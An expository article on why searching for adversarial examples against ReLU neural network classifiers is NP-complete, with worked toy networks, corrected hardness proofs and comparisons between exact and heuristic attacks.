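# Finding adversarial examples for neural networks: NP-completeness and the practical cost

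## What it means to search for an adversarial example

An adversarial example is an input chosen to make a neural network give a wrong answer. It usually differs only slightly from an ordinary input that the network handles correctly. A typical case is a photograph with faint noise added, which looks like the same photograph to a person but which the network labels as something else. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues named the phenomenon in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They treated the search as an optimisation problem, with the goal of finding the smallest change to an image that makes the network mislabel it. Solving this exactly looked hard, so they looked for approximate solutions with L-BFGS, a standard numerical optimiser, and found an adversarial example for every image they tried.

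Theorists have since proved that deciding whether an adversarial example exists near a given input is NP-complete, so nobody has a fast general method for it. Yet practitioners produce adversarial examples in bulk on ordinary graphics cards. How both can be true depends on exactly what each group is searching for.

### Networks, balls and a two-unit example

A classifier is a function $f$ that takes an input $x$, such as the pixel values of an image, and returns one label from a fixed list. The hardness proofs concern classifiers built as ReLU (rectified linear unit) networks. Each unit in such a network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up, adds a constant called the bias, and passes on the result if it is positive or zero if it is not. A unit is on if its result is positive and off otherwise. The activation pattern is the list of which units are on and off for a given input. As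 long as the pattern stays the same, the output is a linear function of the input, and its slope changes only when a unit switches on or off.

Two units are enough to show this. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, use a tiny network that takes a single number $x$ and computes

$$z = \max(0,\ \tfrac12 - x) + \max(0,\ x - \tfrac12) - \tfrac12 .$$

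At $x = 0.9$ the first unit gives 0 and the second gives 0.4, so $z = -0.1$. When $x$ is above 0.5, only the second unit is on, so $z = x - 1$. When $x$ is below 0.5, only the first is on, so $z = -x$. The graph is a V with its tip at $x = 0.5$. We can turn this into a classifier by labeling $x$ "outer" when $z$ is greater than $-0.2$ and "inner" otherwise. Everything from 0.2 to 0.8 is then inner, and 0.9 is outer.

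The perturbation ball around $x$ is the set of inputs within distance $\varepsilon$ of it. Distance depends on the norm, and the most common one for images is the max norm, under which each pixel can change by at most $\varepsilon$. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) defines an adversarial example for $x$ as an input $x'$ in that ball with $f(x') \neq f(x)$. In the toy network, the nearest adversarial example for 0.9 is 0.8, at distance 0.1. The ball of radius 0.05 around 0.9 therefore contains none, while the ball of radius 0.15 contains some, such as 0.78.

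This definition does not involve the correct answer. A changed label is wrong only if the network was right about $x$ and the ball is too small for the right answer to change inside it. For images, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) justifies very small balls on the grounds that an 8-bit image file discards any difference below 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier should not react to one. The paper's experiments on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, allowed much larger changes of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Calling those results mistakes depended on people still being able to read the digits.

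### Deciding, finding and minimising

Given a network, an input and a radius, one can pose three tasks: deciding whether the ball of that radius around the input contains an adversarial example, finding one, and minimising, which means finding the one nearest to the input.

Finding the smallest distance to an adversarial example also solves the problems of deciding whether one exists within a given radius and of finding one. If the nearest example to 0.9 is at distance 0.1, we know the answer for every radius. A reliable method for deciding can in turn approximate the smallest distance. Suppose it answers yes for radius 0.2, yes for 0.1, no for 0.05 and no for 0.075. Each answer after the first halves the range that contains the smallest distance, and twenty halvings reduce that range to about a millionth of its starting size. A method for deciding can also be used to find a solution. In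 *The P versus NP Problem*, the computer scientist Stephen Cook shows how to do this for logical formulas by fixing one variable at a time and asking after each step whether a solution still exists. He notes that every NP-complete problem allows an efficient conversion of this kind.

So in theory, if any one of the three tasks can be done fast, the other two can as well. In practice the differences between them matter, because most people who attack a network only need to find an adversarial example. They don't much care whether a closer one exists, and if the search fails on one image, they can try another.

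### What "NP-complete" means

Complexity theory sorts yes-or-no problems by how the number of steps needed to solve them grows with the size of the input. P is the class of problems that some algorithm solves in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial, such as $n^3$ for an input of size $n$. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* contrasts polynomial growth with exponential growth. At $n = 100$, $n^3$ is a million, while $2^n$ is about $10^{30}$. A machine doing a billion steps a second would take a thousandth of a second to complete $n^3$ steps and about forty trillion years to complete $2^n$.

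The standard example of a problem that seems to sit on the wrong side of this line is 3-SAT. An instance is a logical formula made of clauses, each of which joins three variables or negated variables with "or". The question is whether some assignment of true and false makes every clause true. Cook gives this one:

$$(P \vee Q \vee R) \wedge (\neg P \vee Q \vee \neg R) \wedge (P \vee \neg Q \vee S) \wedge (\neg P \vee \neg R \vee \neg S)$$

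Setting $P$ and $Q$ to true and $R$ and $S$ to false satisfies the formula, which we can check by looking at each clause once. Finding this assignment by brute force means trying up to 16 assignments, and with a hundred variables, up to $2^{100}$. Cleverer algorithms skip most of these, but no known algorithm runs in polynomial time on every formula.

NP (short for "nondeterministic polynomial", not "non-polynomial") is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every yes answer has a short certificate that an algorithm can verify in polynomial time. For 3-SAT, the certificate is a satisfying assignment. For adversarial examples on digital images, it can be the example itself, because one can run the network on it, compare the labels and measure its distance from the original image.

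No single example can prove that a formula has no satisfying assignment, or that a ball contains no adversarial example. Asking whether a solution is absent, rather than present, turns a problem in NP into one in coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have short certificates. Most researchers expect that the hardest problems in coNP have no short certificates for their "yes" answers. The claim that a network is safe around a given input is a "yes" answer to a problem of this kind.

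A reduction is a fast translation from one problem into another that preserves the answer. If a program can quickly turn any 3-SAT formula into a network and an input, such that the formula has a solution exactly when the input has an adversarial example, then a fast method for finding adversarial examples would also solve 3-SAT quickly. The search is therefore at least as hard as 3-SAT. A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and every problem in NP reduces to it. Cook showed in 1971 that 3-SAT is NP-complete, so a reduction from 3-SAT is enough to show that a new problem is just as hard. Marro and Lombardi reduce 3-SAT to the search for adversarial examples in ReLU classifiers by building a network that computes the formula. Proving that no adversarial example exists is therefore coNP-complete.

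None of this proves that the search takes exponential time, because whether P equals NP is still an open question. Most complexity theorists believe the two classes differ. The Clay Mathematics Institute has offered a million-dollar prize for settling the question, according to Scientific American's *The Most Important Unsolved Problem in Computer Science*.

Even if P and NP differ, worst-case hardness means only that no efficient algorithm solves every instance. Many instances may still be easy. For example, setting every variable to true satisfies any 3-SAT formula without negations, however long it is. Cook points out that P and NP could differ even if every problem in NP had an algorithm that was fast on "most" inputs. Marro and Lombardi also chose the networks in the reduction for the convenience of the proof, and they acknowledge that they did not consider how likely such networks are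 to arise in natural settings.

### Exact and heuristic search

An exact search method finds an adversarial example whenever one exists and otherwise proves that there is none. A heuristic search may also find one, and that example is equally valid because running the network confirms it. If a heuristic search fails, however, an adversarial example may still exist.

The toy network shows how a heuristic can fail. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, computes which way to move each coordinate of the input to increase the network's error, then moves every coordinate by the full $\varepsilon$ in that direction. Suppose it starts at 0.9 with $\varepsilon = 0.15$. The label will flip if $z$ falls, and the slope of $z$ is $+1$, so the method steps left to 0.75 and finds an adversarial example in one move. Now suppose it starts at 0.5, which is inner, with $\varepsilon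 = 0.35$. Both units are off there, and by the usual software convention the slope is zero, so the method does not move, although 0.84 lies in the ball and is outer. Restarting from a random point in the ball, a standard remedy, would quickly fix this case. On a real network, repeated failure alone does not show whether the restarts have missed an adversarial example or the ball contains none.

An exact search on the same problem would check each linear piece for a point in the ball that gets the other label. This is easy with two pieces, but a network with $n$ units can have up to $2^n$ activation patterns. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that a solver that naively splits the problem into cases runs into this growth and can handle only very small networks. The difficulty depends heavily on how many units can switch inside the ball. In the ball of radius 0.15 around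 0.9, neither unit of the toy network changes state, so the search only has to check one linear inequality.

Methods also differ in what the attacker can see. The gradient method is a white-box attack, meaning that it needs the network's weights, and it computes the slope for every pixel in one backward pass. An attacker who can only submit inputs and read the outputs has to estimate slopes by trial, or build a substitute network, attack that, and hope the examples also fool the original. They often do. Goodfellow and colleagues found that examples made against one of their networks fooled a second one 40.9% of the time. The NP-completeness theorem concerns the white-box case, so the hardness it establishes holds even when the searcher has a complete description of the network.

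### Why anyone wants them in bulk

One adversarial example shows that a network can fail. Measuring its robustness, meaning how far it keeps its correct answers under a stated kind of attack, requires attacking many inputs and reporting the attack success rate. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a network that classifies handwritten digits, and it misclassified 89.4% of their adversarial examples. This rate depends on the attack as much as on the network. When the search is heuristic, every input on which it fails counts as robust, even if a better search would have found an adversarial example, so measured robustness can only go down as attacks improve.

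The hungrier use is adversarial training, in which the developer trains a model on adversarial examples found against it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as a problem within a problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $y$ for the correct label of $x$, $S$ for the set of allowed changes, and $L$ for the loss, which is large when the network does badly. The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the attacked inputs.

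The inner problem changes whenever the weights do, so examples that fooled the network earlier may no longer fool it, and the developer has to keep making new ones. A hundred passes over MNIST's 60,000 training images would require six million examples, which would take more than eleven years of computing at a minute each. Goodfellow and colleagues say that nobody had experimented much with adversarial training before their one-step method, partly because L-BFGS took so much computation. Training with the one-step method cut the error rate on examples made by the same attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Networks trained on images with random noise of the same size still got between 86% and 91% of adversarial examples wrong, because the effects of random changes to many pixels mostly cancel out, whereas the effects of adversarial changes add up.

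### The puzzle

After proving their theorem, Marro and Lombardi measured how much computing time the search takes. They took about 2,300 test images from MNIST and as many from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, and trained nine networks for each dataset, with between 2,000 and 80,000 parameters. They used an exact solver to look for the nearest adversarial example to every image. The solver, a set of heuristic attacks on generous settings, and some test runs together took about 45,000 core-hours on a computing cluster. They then ran the heuristic attacks again on faster settings, which took about eight hours on one desktop machine with a six-core processor and a consumer graphics card. The distances found by these faster attacks were on average 4.65% above the true minimum for MNIST and 2.04% above it for CIFAR-10.

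Averaged over about 41,000 image-network pairs, the first job took roughly one core-hour per pair and the second took under a second. The ratio is crude because the machines differ and the larger figure includes more than the solver's time. The accuracy comparison leaves out the examples for which the solver failed to establish the minimum, about 12% for MNIST and 16% for CIFAR-10, so we don't know how the heuristics did on the cases that were hardest for exact search.

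Mądry and colleagues expected the inner maximisation to be intractable, but found that simple gradient methods handled it well on networks with and without adversarial training. Katz and colleagues compare the situation to 3-SAT, where solvers often do reasonably well in practice even though the worst case is hard. The comparison is fair, but it does not explain why trained networks should be among the easy instances. Training may produce networks whose structure suits the search. Or these networks may be so fragile that almost any search succeeds, in which case adversarial examples should become harder to find as models become more robust.

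## The proof that the search is NP-complete

The hardness proof builds a network for which the search is hard, and it helps to look at this network before asking why trained networks are so easy to attack.

Katz and colleagues published the first version of the proof in 2017, for a slightly more general question that Sälzer and Lange call reachability. The question is whether a ReLU network has an input that satisfies one set of linear constraints and produces an output that satisfies another. The search for adversarial examples in the max norm has this form. The perturbation ball is a box, which two inequalities per pixel describe, and "the network scores label B above the original label A" is one inequality between two outputs. With ten labels, the search involves nine such questions, one for each other label.

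The proof first shows that the problem is in NP, then reduces 3-SAT to it. Sälzer and Lange found a gap in each part of the 2017 proof and repaired both.

### Membership: the activation pattern as certificate

Katz and colleagues use the input itself as the certificate. A verifier checks it by running the network forward and comparing the result with the constraints. This works for 8-bit images, since every image of a given size takes the same number of bits. But the claim covers real-valued inputs, and a certificate's length must be at most polynomial in the length of the problem's description. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, object that the original proof does not show that a suitable input that short exists. The proof does not rule out a network that can be fooled only by inputs that are irrational numbers, or fractions with exponentially many digits.

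Other kinds of circuit can require very large certificates. If a circuit can multiply its own values together, it can square 1/2 repeatedly, and after $n$ squarings it holds $2^{-2^n}$, a number with $2^n$ binary places. If the input must equal this value, the certificate is exponentially larger than the circuit. A ReLU network multiplies its values only by fixed weights, which suggests that its certificates stay small, but the proof must show this.

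Sälzer and Lange get around the difficulty by choosing a different certificate, the activation pattern. It takes one bit per ReLU, so it is always short. Take a unit whose weighted sum plus bias is $s$ and whose output is $y$. If the pattern lists the unit as on, write down

$$s \ge 0, \qquad y = s,$$

and if it lists the unit as off, write down

$$s \le 0, \qquad y = 0.$$

Doing this for every unit and adding the constraints on the input and output leaves a linear program, which is a set of linear equations and inequalities. Known algorithms solve linear programs in polynomial time.

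The check is sound because the equations force every unit to output exactly what a ReLU would, so any solution of the linear program is a suitable input. It is also complete, because if a suitable input exists, running the network on it shows which units are on, and the linear program for that pattern has this input as a solution. When $s$ is exactly zero, the on and off descriptions agree, so either bit works. If a label flips only when an output strictly exceeds a threshold, the checker uses the linear program to maximise that output and compares the maximum with the threshold.

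The two-unit network from the previous section illustrates the check. It labels $x$ "inner" when $z \le -0.2$, and we want to know whether the ball of radius 0.15 around 0.9 contains an inner point. The certificate is the pattern "first unit off, second unit on", which gives $x \ge \tfrac12$ and $z = x - 1$. Every $x$ from 0.75 to 0.8 satisfies these constraints together with $0.75 \le x \le 1.05$ and $z \le -0.2$. The pattern "first on, second off" would require $x \le \tfrac12$, which contradicts $x \ge 0.75$, so that linear program has no solution. Proving that a ball is safe requires showing that every pattern fails.

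By a standard result, a linear program with rational coefficients that has an optimal solution also has one of polynomial length. So whenever some input meets the constraints, a short one does too, and the certificate that Katz and colleagues proposed works. Their claim was correct, though their argument for it had a gap. Sälzer and Lange wrote in their 2021 conference paper that an argument for short inputs might exist but that they knew of none. They give one in a paragraph of the final journal version.

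The other consequence is that the difficulty lies in choosing the ReLU pattern, and the number of inputs matters much less. An exact search on a network with $k$ ReLUs can try every pattern with at most $2^k$ linear programs. If $k$ is fixed, this takes polynomial time however many inputs the network has. A network with ten ReLUs and a million pixels needs at most 1,024 linear programs, each large but manageable. With 300 ReLUs, there are about $10^{90}$ patterns.

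Solver developers usually write the on-off choice as a 0-1 variable, which turns the problem into a mixed-integer linear program. Sälzer and Lange point out that this translation needs a known upper and lower bound on each unit's sum, so it can't prove membership in NP when the input is unrestricted. These bounds always exist inside a perturbation ball, so the objection doesn't apply to adversarial examples.

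### Hardness: a network that evaluates a formula

For the second half, Katz and colleagues build a network that computes a 3-SAT formula. Each variable becomes one input, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Small pieces of network, which they call gadgets, do the logic. The gadget for "not" computes $1 - x$. The gadget for a clause with literals $q_1, q_2, q_3$ (a literal is a variable or its negation) computes

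$$1 - \max(0,\ 1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3).$$

If no literal is true, this gives $1 - 1 = 0$. If one is true, it gives $1 - 0 = 1$. If two or three are true, the expression inside the maximum is negative, so the ReLU returns 0 and the gadget's output is still 1. The last gadget adds the outputs of all $m$ clauses, and the output constraint requires the total to be $m$. Without the ReLU, a clause with three true literals would contribute 3 and could make up for two clauses with none.

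Cook's formula from the previous section has four clauses:

$$(P \vee Q \vee R) \wedge (\neg P \vee Q \vee \neg R) \wedge (P \vee \neg Q \vee S) \wedge (\neg P \vee \neg R \vee \neg S)$$

With $P = Q = 1$ and $R = S = 0$, the four clauses have 2, 2, 1 and 2 true literals, so every clause gadget outputs 1 and the total is 4, as required. With all four variables at 0, the first clause has no true literal and the total is 3.

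The argument so far assumes that every input is 0 or 1, but networks also accept values in between. If every input is 1/2, then every literal, negated or not, is worth 1/2, every clause adds up to 3/2, every clause gadget outputs 1, and the total is $m$. This happens for every formula, including those that no assignment satisfies. Linear constraints on the inputs alone can't prevent it, because any set of linear inequalities that allows both 0 and 1 also allows 1/2.

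### The gadget that let everything through

Katz and colleagues saw the problem and added one more gadget for each variable. They restrict $x$ to the range from 0 to 1, pick a very small $\varepsilon$ (a parameter of the proof here, not the radius of a ball), compute

$$\max(0,\ \varepsilon - x) + \max(0,\ x - 1 + \varepsilon),$$

and require the result to lie between 0 and $\varepsilon$. Their claim is that this holds only if $x$ is within $\varepsilon$ of 0 or of 1.

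Sälzer and Lange refute it with $x = 2\varepsilon$. For example, let $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $x = 0.2$. The first maximum is $\max(0, -0.1) = 0$ and the second is $\max(0, -0.7) = 0$, so the sum is 0, which is in the permitted range although 0.2 is not within 0.1 of 0 or 1. Every $x$ from 0 to 1 passes as long as $\varepsilon$ is at most 1/2, because the sum is $\varepsilon$ at both ends, falls to 0 as $x$ moves inward and stays at 0 across the middle.

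The value 1/2 passes the gadget, so setting every input to 1/2 still produces a yes answer for every formula. As published, the 2017 reduction therefore doesn't distinguish formulas that have a solution from those that don't.

The repair is easy, which is presumably why nobody doubted the theorem. Requiring the output to lie between $\varepsilon/2$ and $\varepsilon$ would already exclude the flat middle. Sälzer and Lange report that an extended version of the original paper mends the gadget, though it leaves the gap about certificates open. Their own replacement has no $\varepsilon$ in it:

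$$z = \max(0,\ \tfrac12 - x) + \max(0,\ x - \tfrac12) - \tfrac12$$

This is the V-shaped toy network again, and its output is zero only at $x = 0$ and $x = 1$. The old counterexample $x = 0.2$ gives $-0.2$, and the cheat $x = 0.5$ gives $-0.5$. Values outside the range from 0 to 1 also fail. For example, $x = 1.1$ gives $0.1$.

With one such gadget per variable, the output constraints are $z = 0$ for every variable and a clause total of $m$. If an assignment satisfies the formula, the same assignment written as zeros and ones is an input that meets all the constraints. Conversely, any input that meets them consists of zeros and ones, so each clause gadget outputs at most 1, and a total of $m$ means that every clause contains a true literal. The network has two ReLUs per variable and one per clause, or twelve in total for Cook's formula, and a program can write it in time proportional to the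 formula's length.

Depth isn't needed either. Sälzer and Lange fold the gadgets into a network with one hidden layer and one output. For $n$ variables it computes

$$y = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big[\max(0,\ \tfrac12 - x_i) + \max(0,\ x_i - \tfrac12)\Big] \;-\; \sum_{j=1}^{m} \max(0,\ 1 - q_{j1} - q_{j2} - q_{j3}),$$

with every $x_i$ between 0 and 1, and the constraint is $y = n/2$. Each square bracket is at most 1/2 and reaches 1/2 only at 0 or 1. Each term of the second sum subtracts something unless its clause has enough truth in it. So $y$ can reach $n/2$ only at a satisfying assignment.

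### A worked example with four ReLUs per clause

*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) uses a related one-layer network whose largest output equals the largest number of clauses that one assignment can satisfy. Soltanalian needed the network for a theorem about noisy weights, but it also gives an adversarial-example problem small enough to work through on paper. He acknowledges in the technical report that he made substantial use of language-model tools to explore the proofs and draft the text, which is another reason to check the arithmetic.

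The inputs range over the unit cube, meaning that each $x_i$ lies between 0 and 1. A plain literal has the value $\ell = x_i$ and a negated one has $\ell = 1 - x_i$. Every clause gets three literal units, one per literal, and one overflow unit, which looks at the mean $L$ of the three literal values. The clause contributes

$$\tfrac23 \sum_{j=1}^{3} \max(0,\ \ell_j - \tfrac12) \;-\; \max(0,\ L - \tfrac13)$$

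to the output $g$, which is the sum over all clauses. At a corner of the cube every literal is 0 or 1, so there are only four cases.

| True literals in the clause | Literal units, weighted | Overflow unit | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Each clause that the assignment satisfies adds 1/3 to $g$ and each unsatisfied clause adds 0, so a corner that leaves $u$ of the $m$ clauses unsatisfied gives $g = (m - u)/3$.

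Points inside the cube could still spoil this, as they did in the 2017 proof. Soltanalian shows that they don't: rounding every coordinate to its nearer end, with 1/2 going up, never lowers the output. His algebra simplifies if one takes it clause by clause. Let $\delta$ be a coordinate's distance from its nearer end. A literal unit with its weight then equals $(\ell - \delta)/3$. If $\ell = 0.8$, for instance, $\delta$ is 0.2, and both $\tfrac23 \times 0.3$ and $0.6/3$ are 0.2. If $\ell$ is below 1/2, $\ell$ and $\delta$ are equal and the unit is off. Writing $D$ for the sum of the three $\delta$'s in a clause, the clause contributes

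$$L - \frac{D}{3} - \max\!\Big(0,\ L - \frac13\Big) \;=\; \min\!\Big(L,\ \frac13\Big) - \frac{D}{3}.$$

If the rounded assignment satisfies the clause, the clause's contribution was at most $1/3 - D/3$ before rounding and is $1/3$ after. If the rounded assignment leaves the clause unsatisfied, all three literals round to 0, so each $\ell$ equals its $\delta$ and $L = D/3$. The contribution was then $\min(D/3, 1/3) - D/3$ before rounding, which is at most zero, and is zero after. Rounding therefore never lowers a clause's contribution, so the maximum of $g$ over the cube is attained at a corner. It equals $(m - u^*)/3$, where $u^*$ is the smallest number of clauses that any assignment leaves unsatisfied.

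As a numerical check, Soltanalian generated 18 random formulas with four to seven variables and 18 to 47 clauses. He found $u^*$ for each by trying every assignment, then used an exact solver to maximise the corresponding networks, which had 72 to 188 ReLUs. The results matched the formula to within $10^{-14}$.

With three variables, there are eight clauses that use each variable once, from $(x_1 \vee x_2 \vee x_3)$ to $(\neg x_1 \vee \neg x_2 \vee \neg x_3)$. If the formula contains all eight, every assignment makes all three literals false in exactly one clause, so $u^* = 1$ and the maximum is 7/3, about 2.33. At $(0,0,0)$, that clause is the first one, and adding up the units gives the same maximum. Of the 24 literals, 12 are true, and their units contribute $12 \times \tfrac13 = 4$. One clause has three true literals and overflows by 2/3, three clauses have two and overflow by 1/3 each,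 and the other four don't overflow. The total overflow is 5/3, which leaves $4 - \tfrac53 = \tfrac73$.

Soltanalian's satisfiable variant replaces the clause that fails at $(0,0,0)$ with a second copy of one that holds there, say $(\neg x_1 \vee \neg x_2 \vee \neg x_3)$. Now $(0,0,0)$ satisfies all eight clauses, so the maximum is 8/3, about 2.67. Counting by units, the 15 true literals contribute 5 and the overflows subtract $2 \cdot \tfrac23 + 3 \cdot \tfrac13 = \tfrac73$, which leaves $\tfrac83$.

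We can turn this into a classifier by labelling an input "high" if $g$ is above 2.5 and "low" otherwise. We start from the centre of the cube, $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, with a radius of 1/2 in the max norm, so the perturbation ball is the entire cube. At the centre every literal equals 1/2, all 24 literal units output zero, and each of the eight overflow units outputs $\tfrac12 - \tfrac13 = \tfrac16$. The output is $-\tfrac86 = -\tfrac43$ for both formulas, so the label is low. An adversarial example is any point of the cube with $g$ above 2.5. There is none for the first formula, where $g$ is at most 2.33, but there is one for the second, where $g$ reaches 2.67 at $(0,0,0)$. In both cases, an adversarial example exists exactly when the formula has a solution.

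### Why this network is awkward to search

The two networks, with 32 ReLUs each, are impossible to tell apart by their behaviour near the starting point. If every coordinate lies between 1/3 and 2/3, every literal is worth at least 1/3, so $L$ is at least 1/3 in every clause and each contribution is simply $\tfrac13 - \tfrac{D}{3}$. Both formulas use each variable once in each of eight clauses, so both networks output

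$$g = \frac83 - \frac83\,(\delta_1 + \delta_2 + \delta_3)$$

throughout this inner cube. The output rises towards all eight corners equally. The difference between the formulas only appears further out, where the literals of some clause add up to less than 1.

The adversarial region is also small. No clause contributes more than $\tfrac13 - \tfrac{D}{3}$, so in the satisfiable version $g$ can exceed 2.5 only near $(0,0,0)$, where the three coordinates sum to less than 1/16. This region takes up less than 1/24,000 of the cube's volume, so uniform random sampling would need tens of thousands of tries on average to find an adversarial point.

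The fast gradient sign method also fails from the centre. All the literal units are exactly at their switching points there, where their slope is counted as zero, so only the overflow units contribute to the gradient. Because the missing clause is the one with no negations, negated literals outnumber plain ones, and one full step increases all three coordinates. It lands on $(1,1,1)$, where the duplicated clause fails twice and the output is 2. The solution is at the opposite corner. Restarting from a random point near the centre works better, because the step then goes to the nearest corner, which is the right one an eighth of the time.

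A cube in $n$ dimensions has $2^n$ corners, so if only one of them satisfies the formula, restarts near the centre hit it once in $2^n$ tries. Ten variables give 1,024 corners and thirty give about a billion. The network grows by only four ReLUs per clause. A formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses becomes a network with 1,600 ReLUs, which is tiny by the standards of image classifiers, but the cube has about $10^{30}$ corners.

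A searcher who has the weights can easily read the formula off them and give it to a good 3-SAT solver instead of trying corners blindly. The solver may finish quickly, but no known solver does so on every formula.

The same construction works for any formula with $m$ clauses. The output at the centre is $-m/6$. The maximum is $m/3$ if the formula has a solution and at most $(m-1)/3$ if it has none, so a threshold of $\tfrac{m}{3} - \tfrac16$, which is the 2.5 used above when $m = 8$, separates the two cases. Deciding whether an adversarial example exists is therefore NP-hard even for classifiers with a single hidden layer and a single output.

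### The theorem for attacks proper

The 2017 theorem is about arbitrary linear constraints on a network's input and output. Attacks could still have been an easy special case, because some of the constraints used in the proof, such as requiring every variable gadget to output exactly zero, are not changes of label. Marro and Lombardi addressed this case in 2023. Their Theorem 3.1 states that deciding whether a max-norm ball contains an adversarial example for a ReLU classifier is NP-complete, assuming the inputs come from what they call a fixed-size, fixed-precision space. In such a space, every input fits into the same number of bits, and any two different inputs are at least some minimum distance $\mu$ apart. Most image formats and arrays of 32-bit or 64-bit floating-point numbers qualify, but the set of all fractions between 0 and 1 does not.

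The assumption makes membership in NP trivial. An adversarial example takes no more bits than the space allows, so it can serve as its own certificate, just as Katz and colleagues wanted. It also helps with hardness. A ReLU network is continuous and can't jump from 0 to 1, but it doesn't have to if no inputs lie in the gap. The function

$$\frac{1}{\mu}\big(\max(0, t) - \max(0,\ t - \mu)\big)$$

is 0 for $t$ up to zero and 1 from $\mu$ upwards, and $t$ never takes a value in between. With such steps Marro and Lombardi turn each coordinate into a clean truth value, true above 1/2 and false otherwise, and compute the formula with ordinary logic. (Their printed step for "or" has a slip, since it outputs 1 even when both inputs are 0. Moving the step to $x + y - 1$ mends it.)

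Their attack also starts at the centre of the cube with radius 1/2. Here the centre counts as the assignment that makes every variable false, which may satisfy the formula, so the network tests for the centre and always gives it label 0. Any other point gets label 1 exactly when its truth values satisfy the formula, so an adversarial example exists exactly when the formula has a solution.

Only the side of 1/2 that each coordinate falls on matters, so an adversarial example in this network can be close to the centre, and the result carries over to other norms. With 100 variables, a corner of the cube is at Euclidean distance 5 from the centre, well outside the ball of radius 1/2. But a point that moves each coordinate only 0.05 towards that corner stays inside the ball and encodes the same assignment. Marro and Lombardi conclude that attacks are NP-complete in these norms too. The same goes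 for targeted attacks, where the attacker wants one particular wrong label, and for any classifier that runs in polynomial time, whether or not it uses ReLUs.

Theorem 3.1 also makes proving that no adversarial example exists coNP-complete. In the worked example, the point $(0,0,0)$ is enough to prove that the satisfiable version has an adversarial example, since anyone can check it by evaluating 32 units. Proving that the unsatisfiable version has none took the rounding argument and a reason why all eight corners fail. That reason fit in one sentence because the formula is so regular. No known proof method is guaranteed to give a short proof for an arbitrary unsatisfiable formula with 100 variables.

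## Which easier versions of the search stay hard

Unless P equals NP, no fast method gives exact answers for every ReLU network. Theorists have also studied easier versions of the problem that require only an approximate distance, or that cover only networks with few inputs, narrow layers or slightly noisy weights. Most of these versions are also hard.

### Approximate distances

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) show in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the distance to the nearest adversarial example within a guaranteed factor of $(1-o(1))\ln n$ for networks with $n$ neurons. They measure distance in the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes to all the inputs. The $o(1)$ term goes to zero as $n$ grows, so for large networks the theorem excludes factors up to about $\ln n$, which is 9.2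 when $n$ is 10,000.

The proof starts from a problem called Set Cover. An instance is a list of $d$ sets that together contain $n$ elements, and the task is to pick as few sets as possible that still contain every element. Complexity theorists had already shown that nobody can approximate the smallest number of sets within $(1-o(1))\ln n$ in polynomial time unless P = NP. Weng and colleagues turn the instance into a network with one input $u_j$ per set, and start the search at the point where all inputs are zero. With $\delta = 1/d$, a gadget computes

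$$t_j = -\max(0,\ \delta - u_j) + \max(0,\ u_j - 1 + \delta),$$

which is positive only if $u_j$ is above $1-\delta$. For each element, the network takes the largest $t_j$ among the sets that contain it, and then outputs the smallest of these values over all elements. The output is positive exactly when the sets whose inputs exceed $1-\delta$ cover everything. Each of those sets adds at least $1 - 1/d$ to the L1 distance, so the distance to the nearest adversarial example is $1 - 1/d$ times the size of the smallest cover.

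Given the sets $\{1,2,3\}$, $\{4,5,6\}$ and $\{2,3,5,6\}$, a greedy search picks the largest set first and then has to add both of the others to cover 1 and 4. Using all three sets corresponds to a distance of 2 in the network. The first two sets alone cover all six elements, so the minimum distance is 4/3.

In the proof, $n$ is the number of elements. Taking the largest or smallest of many values needs several ReLUs, so the bound in terms of actual ReLUs has a smaller constant in front of the logarithm. The theorem also covers only the L1 norm. The network in the proof always has an adversarial example (the input with every entry set to 1), so only the distance to the nearest one is unknown. When it is also unknown whether one exists, no approximation factor is achievable. The network that Marro and Lombardi build from a formula has an adversarial example if the formula has a solution and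 none at any distance otherwise. Even an estimate correct only within a factor of a million would distinguish a finite distance from an infinite one, and so would reveal whether the formula has a solution.

Good approximations are still possible on particular networks. Marro and Lombardi's heuristic attacks came within a few percent of the known minimum on average. Weng and colleagues also present two algorithms that certify a radius with no adversarial example inside it. On small networks, this radius was a third to a half of the exact minimum, and the algorithms ran more than 10,000 times faster than the exact solver Reluplex.

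### Few inputs

The hard networks so far have one input for every variable or set. If the number of inputs $d$ is small, an exact search can list all the regions on which the network is linear and solve a linear program on each. The $n$ units of the first hidden layer cut the input space along $n$ hyperplanes into up to about $n^d$ regions. Inside each region, the units of the second layer are linear functions of the input, so they cut it into up to about $n^d$ pieces. A network with $\ell$ layers, $\ell - 1$ of them hidden, therefore has up to about $n^{(\ell-1)d}$ regions.

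With one hidden layer of 100 units, this comes to about $10^4$ regions for two inputs, $10^{10}$ for five and $10^{20}$ for ten. A second hidden layer of the same width doubles each exponent. A search that solves a million linear programs per second would take a hundredth of a second for $10^4$ regions and about three million years for $10^{20}$. The single hidden layer has $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, activation patterns, and this number is the smaller bound from about fifteen inputs on. Counting regions by dimension therefore doesn't help for an MNIST digit, which has 784 pixels.

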